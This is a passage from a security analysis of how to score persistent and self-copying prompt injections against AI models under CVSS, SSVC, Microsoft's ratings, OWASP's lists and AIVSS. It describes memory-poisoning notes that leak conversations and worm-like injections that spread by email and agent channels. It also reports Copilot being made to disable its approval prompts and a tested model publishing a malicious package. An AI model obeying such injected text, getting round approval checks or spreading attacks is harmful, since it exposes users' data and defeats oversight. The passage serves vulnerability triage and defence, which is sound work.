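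The scorer should base this choice mostly on the write rate. If the write fails, the attacker has to try again, perhaps with new wording. Once a note is saved, the attacker only has to wait, because even a note that rarely takes effect in any one conversation can become almost certain to do so over many, as calculated earlier. Marking complexity High because of the low rate per conversation would leave persistence out of the rating.

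In version 4.0, by contrast, the attack complexity metric covers actions taken to get around defences and explicitly ignores the number of attempts. A model that sometimes ignores injected text fits better under attack requirements, which FIRST marks as Present when an attack may have to be launched several times against one target, as with a race condition (a flaw that works only if two events happen in the right order). An attacker who words the text to get past a fixed restriction, as Radware did with ChatGPT's limits on memory, is overcoming a defence, so complexity is High. A model's training to refuse such text falls between these two cases. The choice of metric hardly affects the score, because version 4.0 puts a vector in the same lower group if either or both are unfavourable to the attacker.

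Getting past a fixed restriction is some of the best evidence that a memory write is a vulnerability, but the bypass also lowers the finding's CVSS score.

#### Attack vector, privileges and scope

The attack vector is Network for a hosted assistant that fetches pages itself. It can be Local for a coding agent that reads a poisoned file on the user's computer, because FIRST's version 4.0 guide treats a program that opens a malicious document as a local target, however the document arrived. Variant A's score would then fall from 4.3 to 3.3 in version 3.1's formula. Variant B should stay at Network, because the guide says to use Network when the attack needs a connection to succeed, such as when a local program is tricked into sending data to the attacker's server.

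Privileges Required is None for an injection delivered by web page or email, since the attacker needs no access to the victim's account. An attacker who targets a shared memory, like that of the health-record agent that Sunil and colleagues attacked, does need privileges if access takes an account that an administrator has to issue. FIRST doesn't count an account that anyone can create for themselves as a required privilege.

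Scope is Unchanged for both variants because FIRST treats a database that serves only one application as part of that application, and an assistant's memory store is normally such a database. CVSS 4.0 has the same rule, with the example of a database that serves only a smart speaker. Scope is harder to choose if the note in variant B makes the assistant collect mail or files from another service. A scorer who followed Microsoft's reading of EchoLeak would then choose Changed, and variant B would score 8.2 with user interaction and 9.3 without it.

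#### Is a false memory a Low or High integrity loss?

CVSS rates integrity loss High if the attacker can modify everything the system protects, or if changing only some of it has a "direct, serious consequence". It rates the loss Low if the attacker can make only limited changes or can't control their effects, and the changes have no such serious consequence.

The hotel note's integrity loss is Low on any reading, because the attacker has changed one entry in one account and can't control whether the user books the room. The supplier note that Chen and colleagues described has the same technical cause, but it led an agent to pay an obsolete account. That consequence is direct and serious, so High is justified. Variant A with High integrity loss scores 6.5. Without user interaction it scores 7.5, the same as EchoLeak's lower published rating.

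A scorer can give High for what the agent did in testing but should be wary of giving it for what a false memory might do. FIRST tells scorers to limit the impact to a reasonable, final outcome that they are confident the attacker can achieve. In its guide's example, a flaw discloses an administrator's password. If the attacker isn't known to have anywhere to log in, only confidentiality is lost. If he already has a low-privileged account on the machine, all three impacts are High, because he can log in again as the administrator. By the same reasoning, a saved payment note is Low until the researcher has shown an agent acting on it.

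Deleting memories is also an integrity loss. Embrace The Red could make ChatGPT delete every memory a user had. FIRST's guide classes deleted files as a loss of integrity rather than availability, because the service itself keeps running. Whether the loss is High depends on what counts as the system. The attacker destroys all of one user's memories but almost none of the data the service holds, so a High rating has to rest on how serious the loss is to that user.

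Organisations that use an assistant can add their own adjustments, called environmental metrics, to the published score. FIRST recommends a High integrity requirement for systems whose data directly informs health decisions. In version 3.1, that raises variant A from 4.3 to 5.0 for a hospital. In version 4.0, High is already the default, so declaring it doesn't change the score. If a false memory could predictably lead to serious injury, as Radware's altered medical history might, the hospital can instead mark the effect on integrity as a safety impact, which does raise the version 4.0 score. These adjustments are the customer's to make, so they don't help a researcher whose report a vendor has rated low.

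### What a one-time leak would score

Suppose the same page instead made the assistant send the current conversation to the attacker once and save nothing. If the scorer gives this leak the same metric values as variant B, it gets the same score, 7.1 with user interaction and 8.2 without. Yet variant B gives the attacker every conversation until the user finds the note.

But a scorer may give the two attacks different metric values, and the gap between their scores then depends on which metrics the scorer thinks differ. The scores here assume unchanged scope, low attack complexity and, in version 4.0, no special attack requirements and no harm to other systems.

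| Attack | Impact letters | 3.1, interaction Required | 3.1, no interaction | 4.0, Passive interaction | 4.0, no interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A, false preference | C:N/I:L | 4.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| Variant B, continuing leak | C:H/I:L | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.1 | 8.8 |
| One-time leak, same letters as B | C:H/I:L | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.1 | 8.8 |
| One-time leak, no integrity loss | C:H/I:N | 6.5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
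| One-time leak of limited data | C:L/I:N | 4.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 6.9 |

A scorer might rate variant B's integrity impact as low (I:L) because the note alters stored data, and rate the one-time leak's as none. Persistence then adds 0.6 or 0.7 points in version 3.1 and at most 0.1 in version 4.0. But an injection can get I:L without persisting, as Microsoft gave EchoLeak that rating although Copilot stored nothing.

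Confidentiality makes a much larger difference. If leaking one conversation is a limited loss and leaking a long run of them is a serious one, the one-time leak gets Low and variant B gets High. Persistence then adds almost three points to the version 3.1 score, enough to move the finding from Medium to High.

FIRST's definitions give some support for counting this way. The impact definitions mention persistence only under availability, where an outage can be total whether it ends with the attack or continues afterwards. The same passage describes a flaw that leaks a small amount of a computer's working memory with each attack until the service stops, and FIRST lets the scorer rate the accumulated result as High. A scorer could treat conversations stolen one at a time in the same way. The analogy is imperfect because the repeated memory leaks eventually cause a new kind of harm, an outage,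 while stealing a hundred conversations only adds to the same kind of harm.

The argument doesn't always give Variant B a higher rating than the one-time leak. One conversation can contain a password or a diagnosis, so a scorer who assumes the reasonable worst case may rate the one-time leak High, which is the top of the scale's three values.

Variant B's High rating therefore depends on what the tests showed. If the researcher demonstrated only that the instruction was saved, the final outcome the analyst can be confident of is a changed memory, which gets variant A's score. Evidence of data arriving at a test server from several later conversations supports High much better than a saved note and a description of what it would do.

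When an attack chains several vulnerabilities, FIRST asks scorers to list each with its own score and then give a combined score based on the easiest exploitation and the worst impact in the set. In Embrace The Red's 2024 attack on the ChatGPT app, the memory write and the image channel were separate flaws. With the metric values used here, the write alone scores 4.3, the leak alone 6.5 and the chain 7.1. OpenAI closed the image channel, which removed the leak but left the memory write, rated 4.3. Listing all three scores makes the remaining flaw visible, whereas listing only the 7.1 suggests that the fix solved the whole problem.

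### Version 4.0's Recovery label

Version 4.0 added several supplemental metrics, which describe a vulnerability without changing its score. One of them, Recovery, seems designed for persistence. Its value is Automatic if the system recovers by itself after an attack, User if someone has to intervene, and Irrecoverable if the user can't restore it.

The poisoned note stays until the victim deletes it, which suggests a Recovery value of User for both variants. But FIRST defines Recovery as the recovery of services "in terms of performance and availability". An assistant with a false hotel preference is as fast and available as before, so there is no service to recover. A scorer who reads the definition strictly would have to either leave the label undefined or choose Automatic, which could mislead readers into thinking the attack ends by itself.

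CVSS describes only one kind of persistent injection fairly well, a poisoned memory that stops the assistant from working, such as a note telling it to refuse every request. The outage outlasts the attack, and the user has to find and delete the note to end it. CVSS can describe this case because its availability definition counts lasting outages and its Recovery metric records how they end.

Adding a Recovery label does not change the CVSS score. Variant B scores 7.1 with or without R:U in its vector. The label is optional, and vendors supply it while customers decide how much weight to give it. A bounty programme could move findings marked User or Irrecoverable up a severity band, but that would be its own rule. It would also be a poor test for memory poisoning if scorers disagreed about whether the label applies.

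For memory poisoning, User is still the more informative choice, as long as the report explains it in a sentence beside the vector. That sentence should include whether deleting the entry worked, since some agents in tests by Chen and colleagues failed to remove the hostile content when asked to clean up. Another supplemental metric, Response Effort, measures how hard it is for customers to respond, based on the quickest available response. It would normally be Low for a hosted assistant whose users can delete a note, although finding the right note may take some work. The supplemental group also includes Automatable, which concerns spread.

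FIRST lets anyone publish an extension to CVSS version 4.0 with new metrics, which could include persistence. The extension may adjust the score if it leaves the existing metrics and formulas unchanged and records its own metric values in a separate vector. OWASP's AIVSS similarly adds points to a CVSS score.

### How consistently people score these flaws

Variant B scores 5.9 if the scorer chooses Required for user interaction, High for attack complexity and Unchanged for scope, and 9.3 if the scorer chooses None, Low and Changed. The same test results could therefore lead to any rating from Medium to Critical, and a scorer could argue for each choice.

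EchoLeak shows that real scorers differ too. Microsoft scored it 9.3, while Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a score of 7.5 from a vector with unchanged scope and no integrity loss. Those two metrics account for the whole difference between Critical and High. CISA, which labels vulnerabilities with a separate method, recorded the technical impact as "partial" on 11 June 2025 and as "total" three days later, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

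There was more agreement about Spring AI. Sonatype's *CVE-2026-41713* (2026) scored it 8.8 on CVSS 4.0, and Cybersecurity Help's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements in Output Used by a Downstream Component* (2026) has the same base metric values. These match VMware's choices so closely that both companies may have converted its vector, in which case all three reflect a single judgement. Cybersecurity Help also added a threat metric for the absence of reported attacks and public exploit code, which lowers the final score.

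In a December 2024 study, *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan collected 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types that included jailbreaks, prompt injections and poisoned training data. They had GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity score every attack with CVSS and three other scoring systems, then combined the three answers for each factor and reviewed the reasoning themselves. The scores varied little from one attack to another. The researchers concluded that many of the factors, particularly those with fixed lists of values like CVSS's, distinguish such attacks poorly.

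The result is relevant to persistence because a scale that gives very different attacks nearly the same score will also be poor at separating a one-time leak from a continuing one. But it is weak evidence of how consistently people score attacks, since scorers could agree or disagree regardless of how well the scale distinguishes attacks. The study had no independent human scorers to compare, and only a seventh of its attacks were prompt injections.

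Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked the method by comparing the models' answers with existing scores for nine conventional software flaws. Seven of the nine CVSS vectors matched exactly. One mismatch was over the privileges an attacker needs and the other over the loss of availability. This is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because the flaws' identifiers date from 2014 to 2019 and the models may well have seen the official vectors in their training data. Scoring a new kind of attack from a description is also a harder task.

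Bug-bounty companies have to make the choice anyway, and some have begun to limit where they use CVSS. Intigriti, which runs bounty programmes, explained its position in *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026). Barlow keeps CVSS for AI security findings, such as a prompt injection that tricks a customer-service chatbot into looking up another customer's order, which is an ordinary confidentiality loss. She thinks CVSS stops fitting when the harm is in the model's output, such as hateful or misleading text. Whether such text matters depends on where it appears, and she contrasts marketing for a children's book with an internal company page. For these findings, Intigriti agrees a severity table with each customer, based on the worst outcomes for that customer.

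Intigriti sells this service, and the article offers no data on whether its tables produce more consistent ratings. The distinction is still reasonable, and FIRST also puts financial loss and damage to reputation outside CVSS. However, memory poisoning falls on both sides of Barlow's distinction. Variant B is clearly a security finding. Variant A is an unauthorised change to stored data, which CVSS can score at 4.3, but the user sees only a misleading answer, which Barlow would put in the customer's table. A travel company whose assistant recommends a rival's hotels for months might well rate it above Medium, while the maker of a general chatbot might leave it out.

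## Rating an injection that spreads

The note in variant B makes the assistant send one user's conversations to the attacker until she deletes the note. Variant C adds an instruction for the assistant to email the injection to her contacts, whose assistants may save the note, leak their conversations and email the injection to more people. The harm to each victim is the same as in variant B, but there may be many more victims, and the attacker still has to publish only one web page.

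Neither version of CVSS has a metric for the number of victims. A scorer who wants the copies to affect the score has to find another metric that they change, and the obvious candidate in version 3.1 is scope.

### Whether the next victim is a separate system

In Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming*, one example of changed scope is a flaw in a web application that also affects the visitor's browser. The scope metric has only two values, so harm to one other system gets the same rating as harm to ten thousand.

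With scope Changed, variant C scores 8.2 if the request for a summary counts as user interaction and 9.3 if it doesn't. Both scores are 1.1 points above variant B's, and the higher one is Critical. With scope Unchanged, variant C scores 7.1 or 8.2, the same as variant B, so the copying doesn't raise the score.

Unchanged seems the better Scope rating when the next victim uses the same hosted assistant. The argument for Changed is that she is a different person, perhaps at a different company, who never gave the first victim's assistant access to her data. But one product controls access to both accounts, so the harm stays inside it. The first assistant doesn't touch her data either. It sends her an email that exploits the same flaw in her own assistant. A CVSS score describes one exploitation of a flaw, and this second exploitation would get the same score as the first. If she uses another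 vendor's assistant, that assistant's weakness is a different flaw, and a scorer following FIRST's advice on chains would list it separately.

Microsoft's scores for conventional worms give some support to this reading. ThreatDown's *Get patching! Wormable Windows flaw headlines Patch Tuesday* describes a 2021 flaw that an attacker could trigger with a single crafted network packet. Microsoft scored it 9.8, the highest score that version 3.1 allows with unchanged scope. Another wormable flaw, in Windows DNS Server, got the maximum score of 10, which requires changed scope, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft reveals rare 'wormable' bug found in Windows servers*. Both flaws could spread, so something other than spread must have decided the scope. EchoLeak's scope was also rated Changed, although it didn't copy itself.

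A scorer could still choose Changed for variant C because the assistant sends the copies through a separate mail service. Microsoft seems to have reasoned this way about EchoLeak, but the same objection applies, since the assistant already had permission to use the mailbox. An injection that sent one unwanted message to one colleague would also get the same increase under this reasoning.

Tenable says users found scope confusing and hard to measure, but version 4.0 raises much the same question. The scorer must decide whether the next victim's assistant is a "subsequent" system, meaning any other system the attack harms. If it is, and it suffers a High loss of confidentiality and a Low loss of integrity, the score rises above variant B's. If the scorer rates all the harm to that assistant as Low, the score stays the same as variant B's, because the lookup table moves a vector to a higher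 group only for High harm to such a system.

| How the scorer treats the next victim's assistant | 3.1, interaction Required | 3.1, no interaction | 4.0, Passive interaction | 4.0, no interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the same system | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.1 | 8.8 |
| A separate system with a High loss of confidentiality | 8.2 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 9.2 |

Another option is to leave scope unchanged and rate the first victim's integrity loss as High, because the attacker can now send email in her name. That gives a score of 8.1 with user interaction in version 3.1. This is easier to defend than a change of scope if the researcher has shown that the messages could do serious damage. But the rating would be based on the forged email, so it would be the same if the email contained no copy of the injection.

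### The Automatable label and SSVC

The closest thing to a spread metric in version 4.0 is Automatable, a supplemental metric. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a vulnerability research group at Carnegie Mellon University, publishes the definition in *Automatable (CVSS)*. The scorer answers Yes if attackers can reliably automate four steps across many targets: finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. The definition gives a "wormable" vulnerability as an example. When FIRST released version 4.0, Naraine's *FIRST Releases CVSS 4.0 Vuln Scoring Standard* explained the label simply as "wormable".

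A scorer could fairly mark a flaw like EchoLeak Automatable even though it doesn't spread. An attacker with a list of addresses could send the EchoLeak email to thousands of people with a short script, and each copy would work on its own. The label separates attacks that scale from attacks that need work on each target, and self-copying is one way to scale.

Variant C is hard to label. The first victim has to bring the attacker's page to her assistant, which the attacker can't reliably automate, but later victims receive an email. If their assistants process incoming mail without being asked, all four steps run automatically and Yes is the right answer. If an assistant reads the email only when its user asks about that message, No is safer. Scorers could reasonably disagree about an assistant that reads the inbox whenever its user asks a routine question about her mail.

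Choosing AU:Y or AU:N wouldn't affect the score, because Automatable is a supplemental metric. Variant C, with Passive interaction and no harm to subsequent systems, scores 7.1 either way.

The same question does affect the result in Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method for deciding how soon to fix a flaw. An organisation answers a few questions, and a decision tree turns the answers into a recommended urgency rather than a score. CERT/CC says the CVSS and SSVC versions of Automatable were developed together and are meant to be interchangeable, except that CVSS lets the scorer leave the answer undefined. CISA's labels on CVE records, such as those on GitLab's flaw, are SSVC answers.

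An organisation can therefore treat spread as a reason to act quickly without deciding whether it makes the flaw more severe. That is sensible for a company with software to patch, but it helps a bounty researcher much less. Bounty payments usually depend on severity, and CISA attaches its answers to CVE records, which flaws in hosted assistants often don't have.

### Microsoft's worm criterion

Microsoft's table for AI flaws doesn't mention worms, but its general ratings for software do. The *Security Update Severity Rating System* defines a Critical vulnerability as one that could allow "code execution without user interaction". Its examples include "self-propagating malware (e.g. network worms)" and code that runs without a warning when someone opens an email or a web page. The rating reflects the worst theoretical outcome, and Microsoft publishes a separate index for the likelihood of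 exploitation.

Spread used to be a larger part of the definition. Microsoft's *Free Guide to Security Updates*, from about 2004, said a Critical rating meant there might be a way for malicious code to propagate "without any user touching a key or mouse". The test in the current text is whether the attacker's code runs without the user's involvement, and a worm is one example.

Variant C fails that test if read literally, because the assistant runs no code and only follows text using its normal functions. Microsoft's definition of Important, which covers the compromise of user data, fits better. A researcher could reasonably argue that an instruction the model obeys works like code, since it does what the attacker wants with the victim's permissions. But Microsoft has a separate table for AI flaws, and a triager would probably use that one. Under that table, variant C would be Critical because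 it steals data, provided the attack required no action from the victim. Variant B would get the same rating, so the worm criterion would matter only for an injection that spreads without stealing anything or taking a privileged action.

### Experiments with self-copying prompts

In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (March 2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi described an early experiment on spread, using a worm they named Morris II after an internet worm of 1988. They built an email assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a store of past emails and adds the most relevant ones to the model's prompt. The attacker's email goes into the victim's store. When someone else writes to the victim, the assistant may retrieve the attacker's email, and the model then copies the attacker's text into its reply, along with addresses and phone numbers from other emails. The reply goes into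 the recipient's store, and the recipient's assistant can infect the next person.

Deleting the original email doesn't end the attack, because every infected mailbox holds its own copy. An injection that persists only through repeated delivery becomes much harder to clean up once it spreads.

The researchers used 50 real emails from one author's account and tested 25 incoming emails at ten retrieval sizes each, for 250 queries in total. With 5 to 15 retrieved emails, Gemini Pro always copied the text and leaked data when the hostile email was in its prompt. But the search found that email only 5–10% of the time, so the worm spread about once in every 10 to 20 emails received. With 20 to 30 retrieved emails, the search found it more often but the model copied it less reliably, and the worm spread once in every 2 to 5 emails. With more than 30, the rate fell to about one in ten. GPT-4 also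 reached one in 2 to 5 when the software retrieved 15 or more emails.

These rates are probably underestimates for this setup, because Cohen and colleagues counted a copy only if it matched the original exactly. But the setup favoured the attacker because the assistant sent its replies automatically. Each infected reply began with a long block of the attacker's text, which someone who reviews drafts before sending them would probably notice. The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI and Google through the companies' bounty programmes, but neither company appears to have published a rating.

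A revised version in January 2025 measured longer chains. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the revision used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron, and that about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. Over 20 steps from one mailbox to the next, the attack worked almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its success rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The stolen data went to other people in the chain and not back to the attacker, which weakens the case for rating the loss of confidentiality High under the worst interpretation of the test. The revision also presented a defence that compares the model's input with its output. Cohen and colleagues report that it caught every worm in the test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages.

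The version published at a security conference later that year renamed the attack RAGworm. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025) reports that in this version each infected client compromised 20 new ones within one to three days. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* repeated the email scenario with a newer open model, Falcon3, and a different set of emails, and the attack still worked. So the effect doesn't depend on one old model, although all of these tests used an assistant that researchers built for the purpose.

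*AgentWorm* (2026) tested a more realistic target, attacking unmodified copies of OpenClaw, the agent that Dash and colleagues also tested, on an isolated network. A single message caused an agent to write the attack into its startup file. OpenClaw loads this file into the system prompt at the start of every session, so the agent treated the text as authoritative and passed it on to other agents in shared channels. Matsuoka reports that the whole attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials on five models, and that the text survived all five restarts in each of 90 persistence tests.

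The attack spread further when agents passed on a link or an installable add-on, averaging more than four steps in tests that stopped at five. When each agent had to write the message out itself, the wording drifted and the chain averaged three steps. Running agents in a disposable sandbox stopped the attack completely, but none of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations the researchers could read had the sandbox turned on.

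One result was that a filter that blocked the harmful command didn't always stop the agent from saving the injected text and passing it on. A scorer who looked only at that agent would see no harm and give it a low rating, even though it could still infect another agent with more permissions. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), which tested attacks across several agent platforms, found that letting an agent read hostile content can be more dangerous than letting it write. Testers who check only for unauthorised writes may therefore miss the agents through which an infection enters.

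### The ratings that spreading flaws received

CVE-2025-53773 is a flaw in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, when it runs in the Visual Studio development tools. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains that hostile text in a project file could make Copilot change its own settings, turn off its approval prompts, and run commands on the developer's computer. Rehberger demonstrated the commands, and described spread as the next step, in which the attacker's code would plant the same text in the developer's other projects and upload them for colleagues to download. He reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in August.

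Microsoft scored the vulnerability 7.8, with user interaction Required and scope Unchanged, according to MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). The official description mentions local code execution by an attacker but not spread. In its SSVC assessment, CISA rated exploitation "none", automatable "no" and technical impact "total". Microsoft rated the severity Important and exploitation "less likely", according to STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025). The Important rating is consistent with Microsoft's criterion, because the developer has to work with an infected project before anything happens.

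Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-32853* (2025) does mention spread, saying the flaw may lead to "wormable command execution", but it leaves the score at 7.8. If Microsoft had chosen scope Changed, the score would have been 8.6, which is still High. CISA's "no" is also defensible, because colleagues have to download a project and use Copilot on it. But spread through shared projects has been demonstrated. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, in which an injection used code repositories both to persist and to move between coding assistants.

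ZombieAgent, the attack on ChatGPT that Radware reported in September 2025, included a spreading version separate from the poisoned memory. Radware and SecurityWeek both describe an email that told ChatGPT to collect addresses from the victim's inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which then mailed the same text to each address. This doesn't count as spreading under a strict definition, which requires the compromised assistant to pass the injection on itself, and Radware's phrase "autonomous propagation" slightly overstates what happened. But an attacker could run the whole process without a human, so Automatable fits rather well.

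CVSS can score stealing the addresses as an ordinary loss of confidentiality, without any argument about scope, and closing the theft channel also stops the spread. Radware calls this kind of attack zero-click, but it starts only when the user asks ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, so a scorer could choose either value for user interaction. No severity has been published, so people outside OpenAI can't tell whether the spreading version affected its rating.

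Researchers have also rated a hypothetical worm. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) shows that an email could make Google's Gemini leak the subjects of a user's other emails through the user's browser, and describes how an attacker could turn this into a worm by mailing the same text to the victim's contacts. The paper rates the worm's privacy impact as critical if it steals emails and severe if it steals only meeting details.

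Spread therefore has no visible effect on any published rating here. The evidence is thin because only the Copilot flaw has an official score, and code execution alone accounts for that score.

### Whether it has happened outside a laboratory

Matsuoka's review of public evidence up to 5 August 2026 describes no case of a prompt injection copying itself between ordinary users' assistants. He calls Morris II evidence that such spread is feasible, "not an uncontrolled worm observed on public email systems". His review doesn't cover the last months of 2026, and mail worms that steal data quietly might go unnoticed for a while.

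Some real incidents come close to an injection that spreads. One study that Matsuoka cites examined 98,380 public add-ons for AI agents and confirmed that 157 were malicious, but they reached people through the registries and didn't copy themselves. In another case, which Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, a model under test published a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The package didn't spread from one infected assistant to the next. Both incidents show that malicious material from attackers or a model can reach many systems without copying itself, which is relevant to likelihood.

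### When an outbreak grows

Whether an injection that can copy itself causes an outbreak depends on how many new victims each victim produces on average. Suppose variant C mails 20 of each victim's contacts, 25% of those contacts use an assistant that reads their mail, and the attack succeeds against 16% of those assistants. Each victim then produces an average of 20 × 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.8 new victims. The expected total, counting the first victim, is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5, so the attack dies out after reaching about five people on average.

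If each victim has 40 contacts, each infects 1.6 more people on average and the outbreak grows. After ten rounds of mailing, the expected total is about 290 victims. The formula overstates later rounds because colleagues tend to share contacts, so the injection increasingly reaches people it has already infected. Even with an average of 1.6, an outbreak that starts from a single victim has about a 35% chance of dying out by luck.

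An outbreak grows when each compromised assistant compromises more than one other on average, a threshold variant C reaches at 25 contacts. The same flaw and hostile text therefore produce a shrinking outbreak at 20 contacts and a growing one at 40. Growth can also start without any change to the software. With 20 contacts and a 16% success rate, the outbreak grows once more than 31% of contacts use such an assistant. This makes growth awkward to include in a CVSS base score, which is supposed to stay the same over time and for every user.

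Cohen's laboratory figure of 20 new clients per infected client is far above the threshold of one, but it comes from a network in which everyone uses the vulnerable assistant. If only a quarter of the correspondents did, and nothing else changed, the figure would be about five, which is still enough for rapid growth. Showing drafts to the user or filtering copied text could bring it below one.

Persistence can also raise the average number of new infections per infected assistant above one, the point at which an outbreak grows. Suppose the saved note makes the assistant mail the same 20 contacts a second time, and the two attempts on each receiving assistant are independent. The chance of infecting each one rises from 16% to 1 − 0.84², or about 29%, and the average rises from 0.8 to about 1.5. If the same assistants resist every time, the second mailing infects no more of them. A researcher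 can check for this by sending the same text twice to a test mailbox and recording whether the second result matches the first.

Testing each route by itself can be misleading too. Matsuoka gives an invented example with two groups of agents. Each infected agent in the first, well-connected group infects on average 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in the second. Each infected agent in the second, more isolated group infects 0.45 others in its own group and 0.55 in the first. The outbreak would die out within either group alone, but because the groups keep reinfecting each other, the number of infected agents eventually grows by about 9% per round.

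If the infection rates inside two groups, a and d, are both below one, an outbreak can still grow when the product of the two cross-infection rates exceeds (1 − a)(1 − d). Here the outbreak grows because 0.40 × 0.55 is 0.22, which exceeds 0.25 × 0.55, or about 0.14. An email assistant and a coding agent that share documents could behave like this, so a rater who found that the injection spreads poorly by email alone shouldn't conclude that it can't spread.

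A researcher can measure an injection's success rate between their own test accounts. The outbreak grows if each victim exposes more assistants than one divided by that rate. At 16%, that means each victim must reach more than about six people who use the vulnerable assistant. The researcher can't find out how many contacts a typical victim has or how many of them use the product, but the vendor is much better placed to estimate both. A triager can then compare the threshold with the vendor's usage data without anyone releasing the injection.

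## What OWASP's lists and scoring system add

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of the ten biggest security risks in different kinds of software. The two most relevant to prompt injection are the lists for LLM applications and for agents. Both cover memory poisoning, but neither rates the severity of a particular finding. A separate OWASP project publishes AIVSS, which does produce a score. Unlike CVSS, AIVSS has an input called Persistence, although that input doesn't quite measure whether an injection persists.

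### The list for LLM applications

OWASP (2026) released the current Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August. Prompt injection comes first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, or giving an AI system too much power to act (SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* has the full list). The list ranks kinds of risk, so the hotel note and an injection that steals a company's email both belong under the first entry, LLM01. A researcher who cites LLM01 gives the triager the type of flaw but not its severity.

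The ranking also depends more on opinion than on measured harm. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote among practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking and incident data for one-quarter. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if the ranking had used incident data alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases.

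That may be part of the explanation, but memory-poisoning reports that vendors close as model behaviour will usually be missing from OWASP's data too. The low count is therefore weak evidence that prompt injection is rare or that defences are working.

Invicti reports that OWASP widened LLM01 in the 2026 edition to cover persistence, because an injection written to memory affects every later interaction that reads from that memory. Data and model poisoning has a separate entry, LLM05, which now includes tampering with a model's fine-tuning. This division supports treating a poisoned memory as a prompt injection that lasts, and so does Microsoft's definition of data poisoning.

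It is less clear whether OWASP's list covers injections that spread. Pull request 835, a proposed change to the list, includes wormable injection and memory poisoning among the impacts of prompt injection. I don't know whether OWASP adopted it, so researchers shouldn't cite it as OWASP's position. Invicti's account of the new LLM01 mentions memory, images and audio, and the damage an agent can do, but not injections that copy themselves.

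Other entries cover what a poisoned memory does afterwards. The data-stealing note leads to sensitive information disclosure (LLM02). If it sends the data out through an image address, as in the 2024 attack on the ChatGPT app, it also involves improper output handling (LLM10), which now covers software that automatically fetches outside resources named in a model's output. The hotel note's biased answer is closest to misinformation (LLM07). OWASP moved that entry up two places because the incident data ranked it much higher than the vote did and a wrong answer can now lead an agent to take a wrong action. Vendors could still exclude false answers as content issues, but the entry gives researchers some support for arguing that a false answer can be a security problem.

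In Invicti's account, only the entry on hidden context exposure (LLM08) has a severity scale. This entry covers leaks of system prompts and other text users don't see, and its severity ranges from informational to critical, depending on what an attacker can do with the leaked text. The range applies to the whole category, so a rater still has to decide where a particular finding falls.

### The list for agents

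OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to Invicti, OWASP's LLM list covers a model used as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts, with tools and with memory it carries between sessions. An assistant that saves notes about its user and can search her mailbox has features of both, so a researcher can reasonably cite both lists.

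The agentic list has its own entry for memory poisoning, ASI06 (Memory & Context Poisoning). None of the ten titles mentions an injection that copies itself. The closest are ASI07 (Insecure Inter-Agent Communication), ASI08 (Cascading Failures) and ASI10 (Rogue Agents).

OWASP's AIVSS document maps each of these entries to the risk categories that AIVSS scores. ASI06 corresponds to "Agent Memory and Context Manipulation", which is broader than memory poisoning. It includes hostile emails that an assistant retrieves from a mailbox, though these persist only through repeated delivery. It also includes ordinary flaws, such as a login session that still works after the user logs out. A finding in this category is therefore not necessarily persistent.

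AIVSS has no category for Rogue Agents. OWASP treats a rogue agent as the result of failures in access control, traceability and the enforcement of the agent's goals, so a rater has to score those failures instead. The main match is access control, for which OWASP's worked example is an agent that keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session. That example would be a poor guide for scoring the self-copying email.

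OWASP's agentic list and AIVSS agree about memory poisoning, but OWASP says the list derives largely from the AIVSS categories and isn't independent validation of them.

### How AIVSS calculates a score

The project's leaders released version 0.5 of AIVSS because older scoring systems were designed for conventional software and handle agents poorly, according to Huang in *Decoding the Future of AI Security*. Version 0.8, which appears to be the latest, followed on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

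OWASP's reasoning is that an agent's abilities magnify an ordinary flaw. Its example is an SQL injection with a CVSS score of 8.0. In a passive reporting tool the flaw is dangerous, but an autonomous agent could read the database, work out what the data means and email it to a competitor. AIVSS therefore starts from the CVSS score and fills part of the gap between that score and 10:

1. Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
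2. AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor, rounded to the nearest tenth

The rater scores each of ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1, and the factor sum is their total. The table gives a shortened version of OWASP's rubric and the scores from two of its worked examples. In the memory example, an insider poisons a database that an agent relies on. In the goal example, an attacker gradually changes what an assistant is trying to do.

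| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Memory example | Goal example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
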